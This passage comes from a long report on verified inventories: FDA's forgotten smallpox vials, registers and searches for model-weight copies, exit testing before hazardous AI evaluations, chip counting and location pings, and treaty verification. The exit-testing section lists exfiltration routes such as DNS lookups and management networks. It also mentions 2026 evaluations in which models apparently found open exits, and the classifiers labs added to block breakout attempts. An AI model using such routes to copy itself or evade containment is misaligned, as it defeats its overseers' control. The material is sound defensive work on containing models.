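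Opening the boxes would have revealed them, and it took less than half an hour when somebody finally did it. FDA had missed two obvious occasions to make a complete inventory of its laboratories, one in 1980 and another in 2003, when the government began registering holders of dangerous pathogens. Several laboratories shared the cold room, and nobody was responsible for everything in it. Bernard adds in *Report of the Blue Ribbon Panel* that neither agency had a policy for abandoned material and that their division of responsibility was unclear.

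FDA now requires each unit that stores hazardous organisms to have one responsible person, whose name is posted on it. Scientists who leave must transfer their material to a new owner or destroy it. FDA also searched all its storage areas, including those where it expected to find nothing, and planned a central electronic inventory and unannounced audits. Bernard's panel asked NIH to assign the material in every laboratory and shared space to named people and to update the assignments when staff change.

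### A procedure for a verified survey

The surveyor first lists the rooms, machines, networks and dates the survey will cover, and the hazard to look for. The list should include places that are supposed to be empty, because an inventory of only the places where people expected to find something would have missed the smallpox.

Before anyone searches the zone, someone uses the records to write down what the search should find, such as how many copies there are, where each one is and which exits are closed. A written prediction stops people from deciding afterwards that an odd result was normal. If staffing allows, the searcher should not see the prediction until the search is over.

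The surveyor then calibrates the method on a case where the answer is known. At Dugway, this would have meant adding a few live but radiation-damaged spores to a dead batch and checking whether the test found them. Calibration shows how often the method finds what it is looking for and the smallest amount it can detect. Without calibration, a clean result may just come from a test that doesn't work.

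The surveyor should take measurements while the zone is doing its normal work. The Army found that laboratories prepared extensively for announced inspections and tended to cut back work with dangerous organisms, so inspectors did not see typical conditions. The surveyor records each raw reading with its time, the instrument and the conditions.

Once the first team has finished, an independent checker picks part of the survey at random and repeats it. If the first team searched 200 storage locations and did 20 of them carelessly, a checker who repeats 20 of the searches has about an 89% chance of picking at least one of the careless ones. This works only if the checker can recognise a careless search, so some of the locations should contain the calibration files described below. The checker can be a colleague from another team, although a repeat by an outside auditor carries more weight.

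Each discrepancy needs a quick report and its own explanation. In 2014, about five hours passed between the discovery of the smallpox vials and the call to the NIH official responsible for dangerous pathogens. An FDA manager then packed the vials in a cardboard box and carried them to another building. FDA's later rules call for staff to notify the responsible officials immediately and check the inventory vial by vial.

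The last step is to post the result where people enter the zone, with the date, the method, the error and anything still unexplained. The notice should also identify the rules that the survey applied. The Department of Energy's *Transuranic Waste Acceptance Criteria for the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (2025) dates revision 12 of the plant's rules for incoming waste to 14 August 2025, so a statement that waste "meets the criteria" means little without the revision number.

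### A register of weights

For model weights, the prediction comes from a register with one entry for every copy. Each entry lists the model and version, the file's size and format, the machine or drive that holds it, whether the file is encrypted, and where the key is. It also lists an owner, the reason the copy exists, when someone last saw it, and when it must be deleted. A compressed, fine-tuned or partly trained version gets its own entry.

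Data centres constantly create copies of model weights. Guo and Tomlinson note that hardware in a large AI data centre fails daily and sometimes hourly, and that a single failure can halt a training run that takes weeks. Training software saves checkpoints often so that it can resume after a failure. A 90-day run that saves one every hour produces 2,160 checkpoints. Most operators would delete nearly all of them, but deletion scripts can also fail, so some copies that were meant to be deleted may remain.

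The copies also end up in different kinds of storage. Guo and Tomlinson describe systems that keep data on drives inside individual servers, in shared file systems and in object storage, which holds data as labelled items with no folders. A search that works through folders will miss object storage. The survey should also cover backups, tapes and drives taken out of broken servers.

Guo and Tomlinson argue that an audit at a single point in time cannot keep up with frequent model updates and distributed storage. They call for automatic logging wherever data is handled and for chain-of-custody records that follow data from its arrival to its influence on a model's weights. Continuous logging is probably the only practical way to maintain the register, but a tool may copy files without writing to the log. The register would then be wrong but look complete, so the operator also has to search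 the storage itself.

| Search | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Match file fingerprints | Exact copies under any name | Copies with even one changed number |
| Compare a sample of the weights | Renamed and reformatted copies, many fine-tuned versions | Encrypted copies |
| List all very large files | Most full-size copies | Copies split into small pieces |
| Account for all storage space | Encrypted or disguised copies | Copies smaller than the accounting error, drives that are not connected |
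| Walk through the rooms | Tapes, loose drives, servers awaiting repair | Copies on running machines |

A file fingerprint, or hash, is a short string that software calculates from a file's contents. Identical files have the same fingerprint, and changing a single bit produces a different one. Storage accounting resembles nuclear material accounting, in which inspectors compare what should be in a building with what they measure there. It has limited sensitivity in a large store. A 2-terabyte weight file takes up only 0.004% of a 50-petabyte store, so the operator has to account for the rest very precisely to detect the extra file.

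### Forty copies on the register, forty-three in the zone

Suppose the register lists 40 copies of a frontier model and a search of the enclave finds 43. The surveyor checks the copies against the register one by one and matches only 38. Five of the copies found are unregistered, and two registered copies are missing. The surveyor therefore has seven discrepancies to explain, although the totals differ by only three.

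| Discrepancy | Explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Unregistered | Backup software copied a folder overnight | Delete the copy and change the backup settings |
| Unregistered | A training job saved a checkpoint to a server's own drive after a crash | Delete the copy and correct the restart script |
| Unregistered | A researcher made a compressed version for faster tests | Rate it, name an owner and register it |
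| Unregistered | A former employee's project holds a version that never refuses | Find out who has opened it, then delete it |
| Unregistered | An encrypted archive of the right size has no known key | Treat it as a copy until someone shows otherwise |
| Missing | Staff deleted the copy in March, and the deletion log confirms it | Correct the register |
| Missing | A technician replaced a failed drive and nobody knows where the old one is | Treat it as a possible theft |

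The missing drive is the most urgent of these because its copy may already be outside the enclave, while the enclave's barriers still protect an unregistered copy inside. The danger is much smaller if the drive was encrypted and the key never left the enclave, but the surveyor needs evidence of that from a source other than the register, which was wrong about the drive.

The totals could also have matched by accident. If two copies had been unregistered and two others missing, the search would have found 40, and a surveyor who only counted would have reported no problem.

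After settling these seven discrepancies, the operator should correct their causes. The backup software, for example, will make another copy tonight unless someone changes its settings. FDA likewise addressed the cause of its abandoned vials by introducing an exit checklist for departing scientists.

### When two searches are better than one

No search finds every copy, so the survey should estimate how many it missed. If calibration shows that the search catches 80% of unregistered copies and it found five, there were probably about six, so about one is still hidden.

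A second search can reduce that number. If it also catches 80% of hidden copies, and its errors are independent of the first search's, the two together miss 20% of 20%, or 4%. If the copies the first search misses are all encrypted and neither search can read encrypted files, the second finds nothing new and the two together still miss 20%. Between those extremes, the share that both miss is 4% plus 16% multiplied by the correlation between their errors, or 12% at a correlation of 0.5.

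Comparing the two searches gives a partial check on whether they missed any copies. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Similarly, if there are 25 hidden copies, two independent searches would each find about 20, with 16 found by both. The estimated total is then 20 × 20 / 16, or 25. The searches found 24 different copies between them, so one is probably still missing.

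Suppose a zone holds 25 copies, and two searches both miss the same five because they are encrypted. Both searches find the same 20. The capture-recapture method, which is also used to count fish, estimates the total by multiplying the two counts and dividing by the number of copies found in both searches. Here the estimate is 20 × 20 / 20, or 20, which wrongly suggests that nothing is missing. Because a shared blind spot makes the estimate too low, an operator shouldn't use this method as the only evidence of completeness.

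A better check is to plant test files. Someone outside the search team hides dummy models with the same size and format as the real one but meaningless weights. Some are renamed, some compressed, some split into pieces and some encrypted. The searchers don't know how many there are or where. The share of files that both searches miss measures their combined error without assuming that they miss files independently. With few files, though, the estimate is rough. If a search finds 16 of 20, the 95% confidence interval for its true catch rate runs from about 56% to 94%.

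The operator should also choose searches that fail for different reasons. Storage accounting doesn't need to read a file, so it pairs well with a comparison of sampled weights, which does. Two fingerprint-matching programs are a poor pair, even if they come from different suppliers, because changing a single number in a file defeats both.

### Who can open each copy now

The register should show who has permission to read each copy, but the surveyor needs to check the permissions in the storage system itself. An account can have access because it belongs to a group, inherited the permission from a folder, or is used by backup software that has to read everything. Access of these kinds may not appear on a list of approved people.

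For each copy of the weights, the surveyor obtains a list of every account that can open it at that moment and compares the list with the register. The surveyor then tests a sample of the permissions. An account that should have access opens a harmless test file beside the weights, which shows that the test works, and an account that should not have access tries to open the same file. If the second account succeeds, the surveyor looks for the reason before anyone removes the permission, because other accounts may have access by the same route.

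The test should include accounts used by software. An AI agent, a monitoring tool and a repair script may each have broad access that a person never sees, and the management controllers inside the servers can provide another way in. Logs of past reads can't replace this test, but they can show that nobody has used an old permission so far, which is a good reason to remove it.

### Testing the exits before a hazardous run

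In 2026 several AI laboratories ran evaluations in environments that staff wrongly believed to be isolated. Staff can avoid this mistake by trying to send data out of the environment before they put the hazardous model in it.

The engineer should run the test from the same machine, account and software container (a packaged environment for running programs) that the model will use, because an attempt from an administrator's laptop tests different rules. The receiver should be a server that the operator controls outside the zone, so that no test traffic goes to a stranger's system.

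| Possible exit | Test |
|---|---|
| Direct connection | Try to contact the outside server by every available protocol |
| Address lookup | Look up an internet address that contains a test string |
| Software downloads | Check whether the server that supplies software packages will pass on a request |
| Shared storage | Write a marked file and see whether anyone outside the zone can read it |
| Logs | Put a test string in a log entry and follow where it goes |
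| Management network | Try to reach the servers' management controllers |

Address lookups are easy to forget. A computer that can't open a web page may still be able to look up a website's numerical address, and the name it looks up can carry a little data. Thousands of these lookups can move a password or a small file.

A failed attempt to send a message out of the zone is convincing evidence only if the test would have detected a success. Before the weights arrive, the engineer should open one exit, send a message and confirm that the outside server receives it, then close the exit and try again. Without the first step, a missing message might mean either that the exit is closed or that the server was off.

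If an exit is supposed to be open, the engineer should measure its speed. At a limit of 1 megabit a second, 450 megabytes can leave in an hour. If the engineer sends data as fast as possible for an hour and 520 megabytes arrive, the true limit is about 16% higher than the stated one, and a 2-terabyte file could leave in 160 days instead of 185. The engineer should also measure over short periods, because some devices allow brief bursts above their average limit.

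The result applies only to the configuration that the engineer tested. Changing a network rule or giving the agent a new tool can open a route out, so the engineer should repeat the test immediately before each hazardous run. The simplest way to enforce this is to make the software that starts the run require a recent pass. The software can also repeat the quicker tests every few minutes and stop the run if a test string reaches the outside server.

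An engineer's list of exits will be incomplete, and a capable model may find one that isn't on it. The operator can look for missing exits by putting a less hazardous model in an environment that is identical except that it contains no restricted weights or real credentials, and instructing it to reach the outside server. The operator can close any exit the model finds, but a failed attempt is only limited evidence that the barriers would hold against the restricted model, which is more capable.

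After the 2026 failures, Anthropic began reviewing old evaluation transcripts and tightened its instructions to outside testers. It now also uses a classifier that blocks attempts to break out. OpenAI isolated its most hazardous model more strictly.

Reviewing transcripts can reveal an open exit only after a model has used it. Classifiers and isolation are barriers, so they need their own surveys. An engineer can test a classifier by having a script make a harmless attempt to break out and recording whether the classifier stops it, how long that takes and whether the alert reaches someone who is awake.

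### What a search of the zone cannot prove

A survey can find a copy inside the zone, but it can't prove that no copy has left. Stealing a vial or a drum leaves a gap on the shelf, but copying a file leaves all 40 registered copies in place, so even a perfect search of the enclave would find nothing wrong. Dugway could at least have proved that one lot was dead by using all of it in tests. A weight survey has no equivalent, because the operator can't search every computer outside the enclave.

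Metering an enclave's exits puts an upper bound on how much data could have left through them. Suppose the meter at the only known exit recorded 30 gigabytes in 90 days. That is 1.5% of a 2-terabyte weight file, or 6% of the same file after fourfold compression, so a complete copy did not leave by that exit in that period. But 30 gigabytes is almost twice the size of a 16-gigabyte distilled model, so a complete copy of that model could have left.

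Even for the large model, the conclusion holds only for that exit and only for as far back as the records go. If the model is 200 days old and the operator keeps exit records for 90 days, the operator has no records for the model's first 110 days. An intruder who could change the meter's records could also hide a transfer, which is a reason to keep the meter and its records outside the control of the people who administer the enclave.

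The operator can also look outside the zone for signs of a leak. If a suspicious model appears on the internet, staff can ask it questions to which the restricted model gives distinctive answers. A close match is evidence of theft or distillation and justifies an investigation. This test cannot detect a thief who runs the model privately, because staff cannot query that copy.

The posted result should therefore state what the survey measured, such as "43 copies found, one drive missing, 48 of 50 test files detected, 30 gigabytes transferred out in 90 days". "No weights have left the zone" would claim more than the survey measured, like the "death certificates" Dugway issued for anthrax samples that still contained live spores.

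## Counting chips and checking what they run

An inspector can detect missing chips by counting them, because a chip cannot be in two places at once. The method comes from nuclear material accounting, which the IAEA uses to check that civilian uranium and plutonium are not diverted to weapons. Searching an enclave cannot show whether weights have been taken, because they can be copied and the originals left in place.

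### From plutonium to chips

A nuclear plant declares what it holds and reports every delivery and shipment. If it began the year with 500 kg of plutonium, received 120 kg and shipped 100 kg, it should have 520 kg. If staff measure 517 kg, 3 kg are unaccounted for. Inspectors repeat a sample of the measurements and use seals and cameras to make sure nobody moves material they have already checked.

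IAEA detection goals set how much missing material inspectors should notice and how soon. The amount, called a significant quantity, is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, roughly what a first bomb would take. The time depends on how long a weapon-maker would need to convert the material. It is one month for separated plutonium, three months for plutonium still in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. Measurement error makes the goals hard to meet in large plants. In a plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, a 1% error is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

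Chips suit this system better than plutonium does, because an inspector counts rather than weighs them. A cluster that starts with 10,000 chips, receives 600 and sends back 90 broken ones should hold 10,510. If the count is 10,498, exactly 12 are missing, and the register lists their serial numbers.

The detection goals also have an equivalent for chips. At the working rate assumed earlier for the idle cluster (4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip), someone would need about 3,200 stolen chips to reach 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, but only about 800 to reach it in a year. An inspector who comes every quarter can therefore set a higher threshold for missing chips than one who comes every year.

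Other parts of the system work less well for chips. A bomb takes about as much plutonium today as it did in 1970, but the number of chips needed for a dangerous model falls as chips and training methods improve, so a regulator would have to keep lowering the significant quantity. Plutonium also has to leave the plant to become a weapon, whereas a customer abroad can use a chip over the internet without moving it. The regulator therefore has to check in some way how chips are used, as well as count them.

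The methods in the table run from the least intrusive to the most.

| Method | What it proves | What it presupposes | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales register | Who last reported holding a chip | Complete records and honest resellers | Scattered company and export records |
| Location check | A chip answered from within a certain distance | The chip is on, connected and still has sole use of its key | Prototypes and early commercial use |
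| Site inspection | The chips checked were in the building that day | Access, random selection and the ability to spot fakes | In use |
| Attestation | A genuine chip is running known software | Nobody has copied the chip's secret key | Built into recent chips |
| Workload check | The declared jobs match what the chips did | A record of the traffic, or a trusted place to repeat the jobs | Mostly research |

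### Registers and their gaps

The United States has no central register of who owns each advanced chip. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes one, run by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls. BIS already receives export filings, but these show the total a buyer has ever received, not what it holds now. Only certain approved data centres have to keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

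The records become less complete with each resale. A chip may pass from Nvidia to a server builder, a distributor and a small reseller before it reaches the user, and Nvidia is liable for a later diversion only if it knew of the reseller's plans. Avellar and Grunewald rate document checks as low in effectiveness because anyone can forge a bill of lading. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. The estimate is uncertain because it extrapolates from the schemes investigators have uncovered.

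An owner could also sell working chips after reporting them as broken, unless somebody confirms that discarded chips are destroyed. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 chips would discard about 45 a year.

### Timing a chip's reply

Ping-based location verification uses the speed of light to limit how far away a chip can be. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and returns it, and the server times the round trip. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km in a millisecond, so a reply after 4 milliseconds came from no more than 400 km away. A reply after 40 milliseconds could mean a distant chip or a slow network.

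Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Kuala Lumpur from Shanghai, but not Singapore from the Malaysian data centres just across the strait.

Avellar and Grunewald warn that a smuggler could use a fast private line to make a chip seem nearer than it is, or take over a landmark. A verifier can defeat the first trick by assuming that every signal travelled at the full speed of light, but this widens the circle on the map where the chip could be. The method also can't find a chip in a crate. Crouse (2025), in *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips*, describes an August 2025 Reuters report that US authorities had hidden trackers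 in the packaging of some server shipments, and sometimes in the servers themselves.

CSET compared five kinds of location check and found that only physical inspections and pings were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. It then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and in every one pings found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections. Pings are cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the new firmware would cost under $1 million and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The simulations depend on assumptions about smugglers, and nobody knows how many there are, but the result is reasonably strong because it held in every scenario.

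Nvidia's chips already come with much of what a location check needs. On 30 November 2026 the company announced that neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the software monitors more than 100,000 chips. Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start or how it will check locations in an audit, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Until early November the software was voluntary except for Southeast Asian providers seeking official partner status, and Nvidia did not automatically receive every user's location data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

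### The Chip Security Act and official checks

By early December 2026 the US Congress was close to passing a law on chip location. Representatives introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* records that a House committee approved it 42–0 on 26 March 2026. The Senate added it to its version of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to include the Act in the final version of the bill.

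The industry's main objection has weakened. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said in November that Nvidia representatives had told him in technical discussions that tracking was feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

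The bill lets the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, so it would not necessarily lead to tracking. The US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists on-site audits, pings, and periodic certification by an American company that it can account for all its chips. If nobody checks the certificate, it is only an assumed survey. Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the committee's text calls for "periodic" audits, which need not be random or at short notice. The text also gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement.

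BIS already sends staff abroad for end-use checks, visiting buyers before or after a shipment to see whether the goods are where the licence says. It has too few people to visit more than a small share of buyers. The administration has requested $450 million for BIS for the 2027 fiscal year, but Avellar and Grunewald think this would still leave a gap. They suggest accrediting private auditors, though no such scheme exists yet.

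Nvidia makes its own site visits. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang said the company had "counted every one" of its chips at Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for suspected diversion. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. An official count would carry more weight because Nvidia sold the chips, though its count may well be correct.

### Dummy servers

During a site inspection, the inspector compares serial numbers on the racks with a list drawn up beforehand. A 2026 US indictment describes how this check can fail. Prosecutors allege that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the alleged scheme involved showing inspectors non-working replicas with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers in place of servers that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly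 posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm.

Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors collect the names and credentials of the company's representatives in advance, look for signs that someone has replaced a label, and test whether the equipment works. Video inspections are cheaper, but an owner could substitute an AI-generated feed. An inspector can make that harder by asking staff to do something unexpected, such as open a particular rack or hold up a code.

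BIS could also require owners to send in chips for inspection. It would pick a serial number at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to a nearby US embassy or consulate, which is too little time to fetch it from another country. Avellar and Grunewald rate this option highly, while CSET concludes that mail-in inspections are not secure enough. The main weakness is that an owner could put the right serial number on a different chip. Embassy staff could mostly prevent this if they could switch the chip on to verify its identity, but they would need a test bench and someone who could use it.

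### How many chips to check

An inspector who can't check every chip can still calculate how many to check. Let *N* be the number of chips on the register, *d* the number missing, and *n* the number the inspector picks at random. The chance that one particular missing chip is not among those picked is 1 − *n*/*N*. The chance that the inspector picks none of the *d* missing chips is about (1 − *n*/*N*)^*d*. If the inspector will accept a chance β of missing them all, setting the two equal and solving for *n* gives

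*n* = *N*(1 − β^(1/*d*))

The formula slightly overstates the number needed, which errs on the safe side. For a register of 10,000 chips and β = 0.05, a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip, it gives these results:

| Chips missing | Chips to check |
|---|---|
| 800 | 38 |
| 100 | 296 |
| 10 | 2,589 |
| 1 | 9,500 |

The diverter in the earlier example, who needs 800 chips to reach 10^25 FLOP in a year, would be easy to catch. Detecting a smaller theft requires checking more chips. An inspector who checks a random sample of 296 chips and finds them all in place can be 95% confident that fewer than 100 are missing from the full inventory, but 30 might still be gone.

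The number of checks needed to detect a fixed percentage of missing chips hardly changes with the size of the fleet. Detecting a 1% loss takes 296 checks in a fleet of 10,000 chips and about 300 in a fleet of 100,000. But 1% of the larger fleet is 1,000 chips, and detecting a loss of 100 chips from it takes 2,952 checks. A regulator should therefore set *d* as a number of chips, based on what someone could do with them, and not as a percentage.

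The formula also assumes that inspectors recognise every dummy they examine. If they spot only half of them, they have to check twice as many chips, about 590 instead of 296. If they can't tell a dummy from a working chip, they won't find any dummies even by checking all 10,000.

The 95% chance of discovery depends on random selection. If an owner who has sold 100 chips knows that the inspector always checks the 296 nearest the door, the owner can fill those racks with genuine chips, and the chance falls to zero. The inspector should therefore draw the serial numbers only after the owner has submitted the register, and reveal each one only on reaching the rack. Chips that have passed should stay in the draw for the next visit, or the owner will know which ones are safe to sell.

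The inspection date should be unpredictable too. Otherwise, an owner with two sites could truck the same chips from one to the other between visits. Inspectors can also prevent this by visiting both sites on the same day.

Return requests can spread the work over time. If 100 of 10,000 chips are missing, each request has a 1% chance of being for a missing chip. Ten requests a month would have a 70% chance of exposing the loss within a year, without any visits.

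### A signature from the chip

Attestation proves a chip's identity much better than a sticker does. The manufacturer puts a secret key in the chip and records the matching public key. To check the chip, the verifier sends it a random number, which prevents the owner from replaying an old answer. The chip signs the number together with a fingerprint of the software that controls the chip, and the verifier checks the signature against the public key. A plastic replica can't sign anything, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest screening chips by serial number first and then confirming their identity with attestation.

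TecnoAndroid reports that Fleet Intelligence supports attestation on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. It collects only operating data from the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

If someone extracts the key, another machine can use it to sign as the chip. A smuggler could then leave a cheap computer with the key in Singapore and take the chip to China, and both the attestation and the ping would look normal. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying a chip by its physical peculiarities instead. Their prototype recognised chips it had seen before with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests. Neither method shows what a chip is computing.

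### Checking declared workloads

The last method applies material accounting to chip time. A cluster of 10,000 chips has 21.6 million chip-hours available in 90 days. The owner declares what the chips did, the verifier checks the declarations, and any remaining time is unaccounted for. If the checked jobs and confirmed idle time cover 95% of the total, 1.08 million chip-hours are unaccounted for. At the rates assumed above, that is enough time for about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is too little for a secret run of 10^25 FLOP but enough for one of 10^24.

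The verifier can check a declared training run by repeating part of it. During training, the owner saves checkpoints and gives the verifier a fingerprint of each one. Later, the verifier picks at random a stretch between two checkpoints, runs it again and compares the result. Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that this requires a data centre that both sides trust not to leak the model or the data, which they call "a tall order".

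*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses undeclared jobs. The verifier captures, fingerprints and timestamps all traffic entering and leaving the data centre. If asked later, the owner has to show that the declared jobs account for that traffic. The method doesn't require a processor that both sides trust, but it produces only raw evidence, so someone still has to decide whether a declared job was permitted.

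Limiting what the chips can do may be easier than finding out what they did. Scher and Thiergart favour putting chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and a slow one to the outside. Like an enclave's exit limit, the slow connection can carry a model's answers but not training gradients. This setup would need only small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not have to see any code. However, enforcing a rule against certain kinds of research would require looking at content. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests the most intrusive check, running classifiers over every prompt and answer.

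### Verifying an agreement between states

Two states that had agreed to limit AI could use the same methods on each other. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker and colleagues separate checking that declared uses of compute follow the rules from checking that there are no undeclared uses. They propose six largely independent layers of verification, so that the failure of one does not cause the whole system to fail. Some of the layers monitor chips with external devices, and three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies.

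Most of these methods are not ready for use. Scher and Thiergart judged that inspections could begin at once but the vast majority of other methods needed years of research. One exception is a tamper-resistant processor that could be fitted beside an existing chip to check the chip's memory against the declared job. They thought a version could be designed and tested in under two years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates inspections as deployable now, but quotes an assessment that the most demanding audits, those meant to catch active deception, are "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

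These estimates look more pessimistic than those of Avellar and Grunewald, who expect their methods to be usable within about a year. Much of the difference comes from assuming different opponents. A location check is worthwhile against smugglers if it makes smuggling more expensive, but a check between states has to withstand a government that can take chips apart in a laboratory and might need only one extracted key to conceal a violation.

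### Sites that nobody declared

In the 1980s Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while the IAEA was inspecting its declared facilities. A treaty on AI would have the same weakness. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and finds that they concentrate on controlling known chips. Seven include on-site inspectors, but only two include measures to detect illegal trade in chips.

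Large data centres can be recognised in satellite images by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on such a small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hotel or a hospital, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Four is a tiny sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their detection limit rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

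The proposed limits are far below what satellites can detect. One draft treaty would monitor any group of more than 16 H100 chips and forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s running at the rate assumed above could reach 10^24 FLOP in about a month.

Sales records help show how much could be hidden. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. That number is a rough and very high upper limit on the size of the largest secret cluster. The estimate also supports Scher and Thiergart's advice to follow chips from the factory instead of searching for buildings. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips and their memory, so inspectors could watch new production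 at a handful of sites. Chips already sold would remain hard to find.

A finished model's weights may also contain evidence of the chips used to make it. In November 2026 the researcher Will Depue claimed that the published weights of six Chinese models contained traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, whose export to China the United States restricts. Fakti.bg's *AI's "DNA" reveals China's secrets* explains that a model's starting weights depend slightly on the chip that generates them, and that part of this pattern can survive training. The method gave the right answer for 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. Even if the method is sound, it works only on published weights, and it cannot show where the chips were or whether the company had rented them legally.

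### Secrets and sovereignty

Companies fear that inspectors will learn their methods, and governments fear that a map of their data centres will become a list of targets. Several of the proposals try to limit what the verifier learns. Traffic fingerprints reveal nothing about a job until the owner has to explain it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a scheme in which an auditor sends challenges to random chips and learns only whether each one is busy. A ping locates a chip only to within 20 miles, which is a drawback for customs officers but suits a government that does not want to disclose an exact address.

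A verifier who sees less must take more on trust. A busy chip might be doing permitted or forbidden work, and the verifier can tell which only by looking more closely at the job. Scher and Thiergart suggest that physical access can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet. This is true, but it shifts the burden onto the country being inspected.

Critics of the Chip Security Act also worry about surveillance by the US government. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies that companies would hold the location data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This limits what the government sees, but a foreign customer may object just as much to Nvidia having the data. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that location means little without context, because a chip in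 Singapore might serve an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. That is a good reason to add checks on customers and workloads, but a weaker reason to abandon location checks, since a chip found in the wrong country is worth investigating whoever is using it.

Concerns about sovereignty are harder to resolve with technology. IAEA inspectors enter a country because its government has signed an agreement that admits them, whereas BIS checks enforce American law abroad and still need the host government's consent. Since 2022, US policy has been to put a company on a restricted list if its government blocks a check for 60 days. Belfield proposes a more cooperative bargain in which countries that accept inspection by an international agency may import advanced chips. The offer is attractive only while a few countries control the supply, and it would be more persuasive if those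 countries opened their own data centres to the same inspectors.

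## Deciding when a classification is out of date

Counting chips and searching an enclave can show that a zone matches its records, but not that its hazard rating is still right. The model may have gained new tools since its assessment, or attackers may have become more capable. An operator therefore needs rules for when to reassess an asset.

### A date, a change or a discovery

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* requires American chemical plants to repeat their process hazard analysis at least every five years. In this analysis, a team works out what could go wrong in a process and what would prevent it. The team must include someone who knows the process and someone who knows the method of analysis, and it must confirm that the analysis matches the current process. Five years may suit a plant whose chemistry hardly changes.

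Because a change can make the analysis wrong long before the five years are up, the same regulations require a procedure called management of change. Before altering chemicals, equipment, technology or procedures, the employer considers the technical reason, the effect on safety, how long the change will last and who must authorise it. The only exemption is for a "replacement in kind", which meets the original design specification. A data centre could apply the same exemption when it replaces a failed accelerator with an identical one. A new checkpoint under an old model name would not qualify, because no specification guarantees that it will behave like the previous one.

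Sometimes someone learns that the analysis was wrong from the start, even though nothing has changed since. The US Department of Energy (DOE) handles this at its nuclear facilities through the unreviewed safety question process. Under the rule, reproduced in FindLaw's *Unreviewed safety question process*, the contractor running the facility must put it in a safe condition, notify DOE, determine whether the problem goes beyond what DOE has approved, and submit a safety evaluation before lifting any restrictions.

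The Department of Energy's advisory *Implementation Guide for Use in Addressing Unreviewed Safety Question Requirements* (2022) gives the example of a safety analysis that lists three pumps for a facility with only two. A potential error is enough to start a review. The contractor should take no more than 7 days to decide whether the analysis may be inadequate and no more than another 7 to determine whether DOE must approve the solution. If DOE approval is required, the safety evaluation should follow within 30 days.

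Contractors use the same process to screen proposed changes. They can proceed without DOE's approval unless a change could make a known accident or equipment failure more likely or more harmful, or create a new kind of accident or failure. The guide gives the example of a drinking-water pipe rerouted above the electrical controls for safety equipment. The pipe has no safety function, but a leak could disable that equipment. DOE does not allow a graded approach here, so reviewers can't skip steps even if a facility seems less hazardous. That is sensible, because the process may reveal that the facility's grade is wrong.

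### How Texas City missed all three triggers
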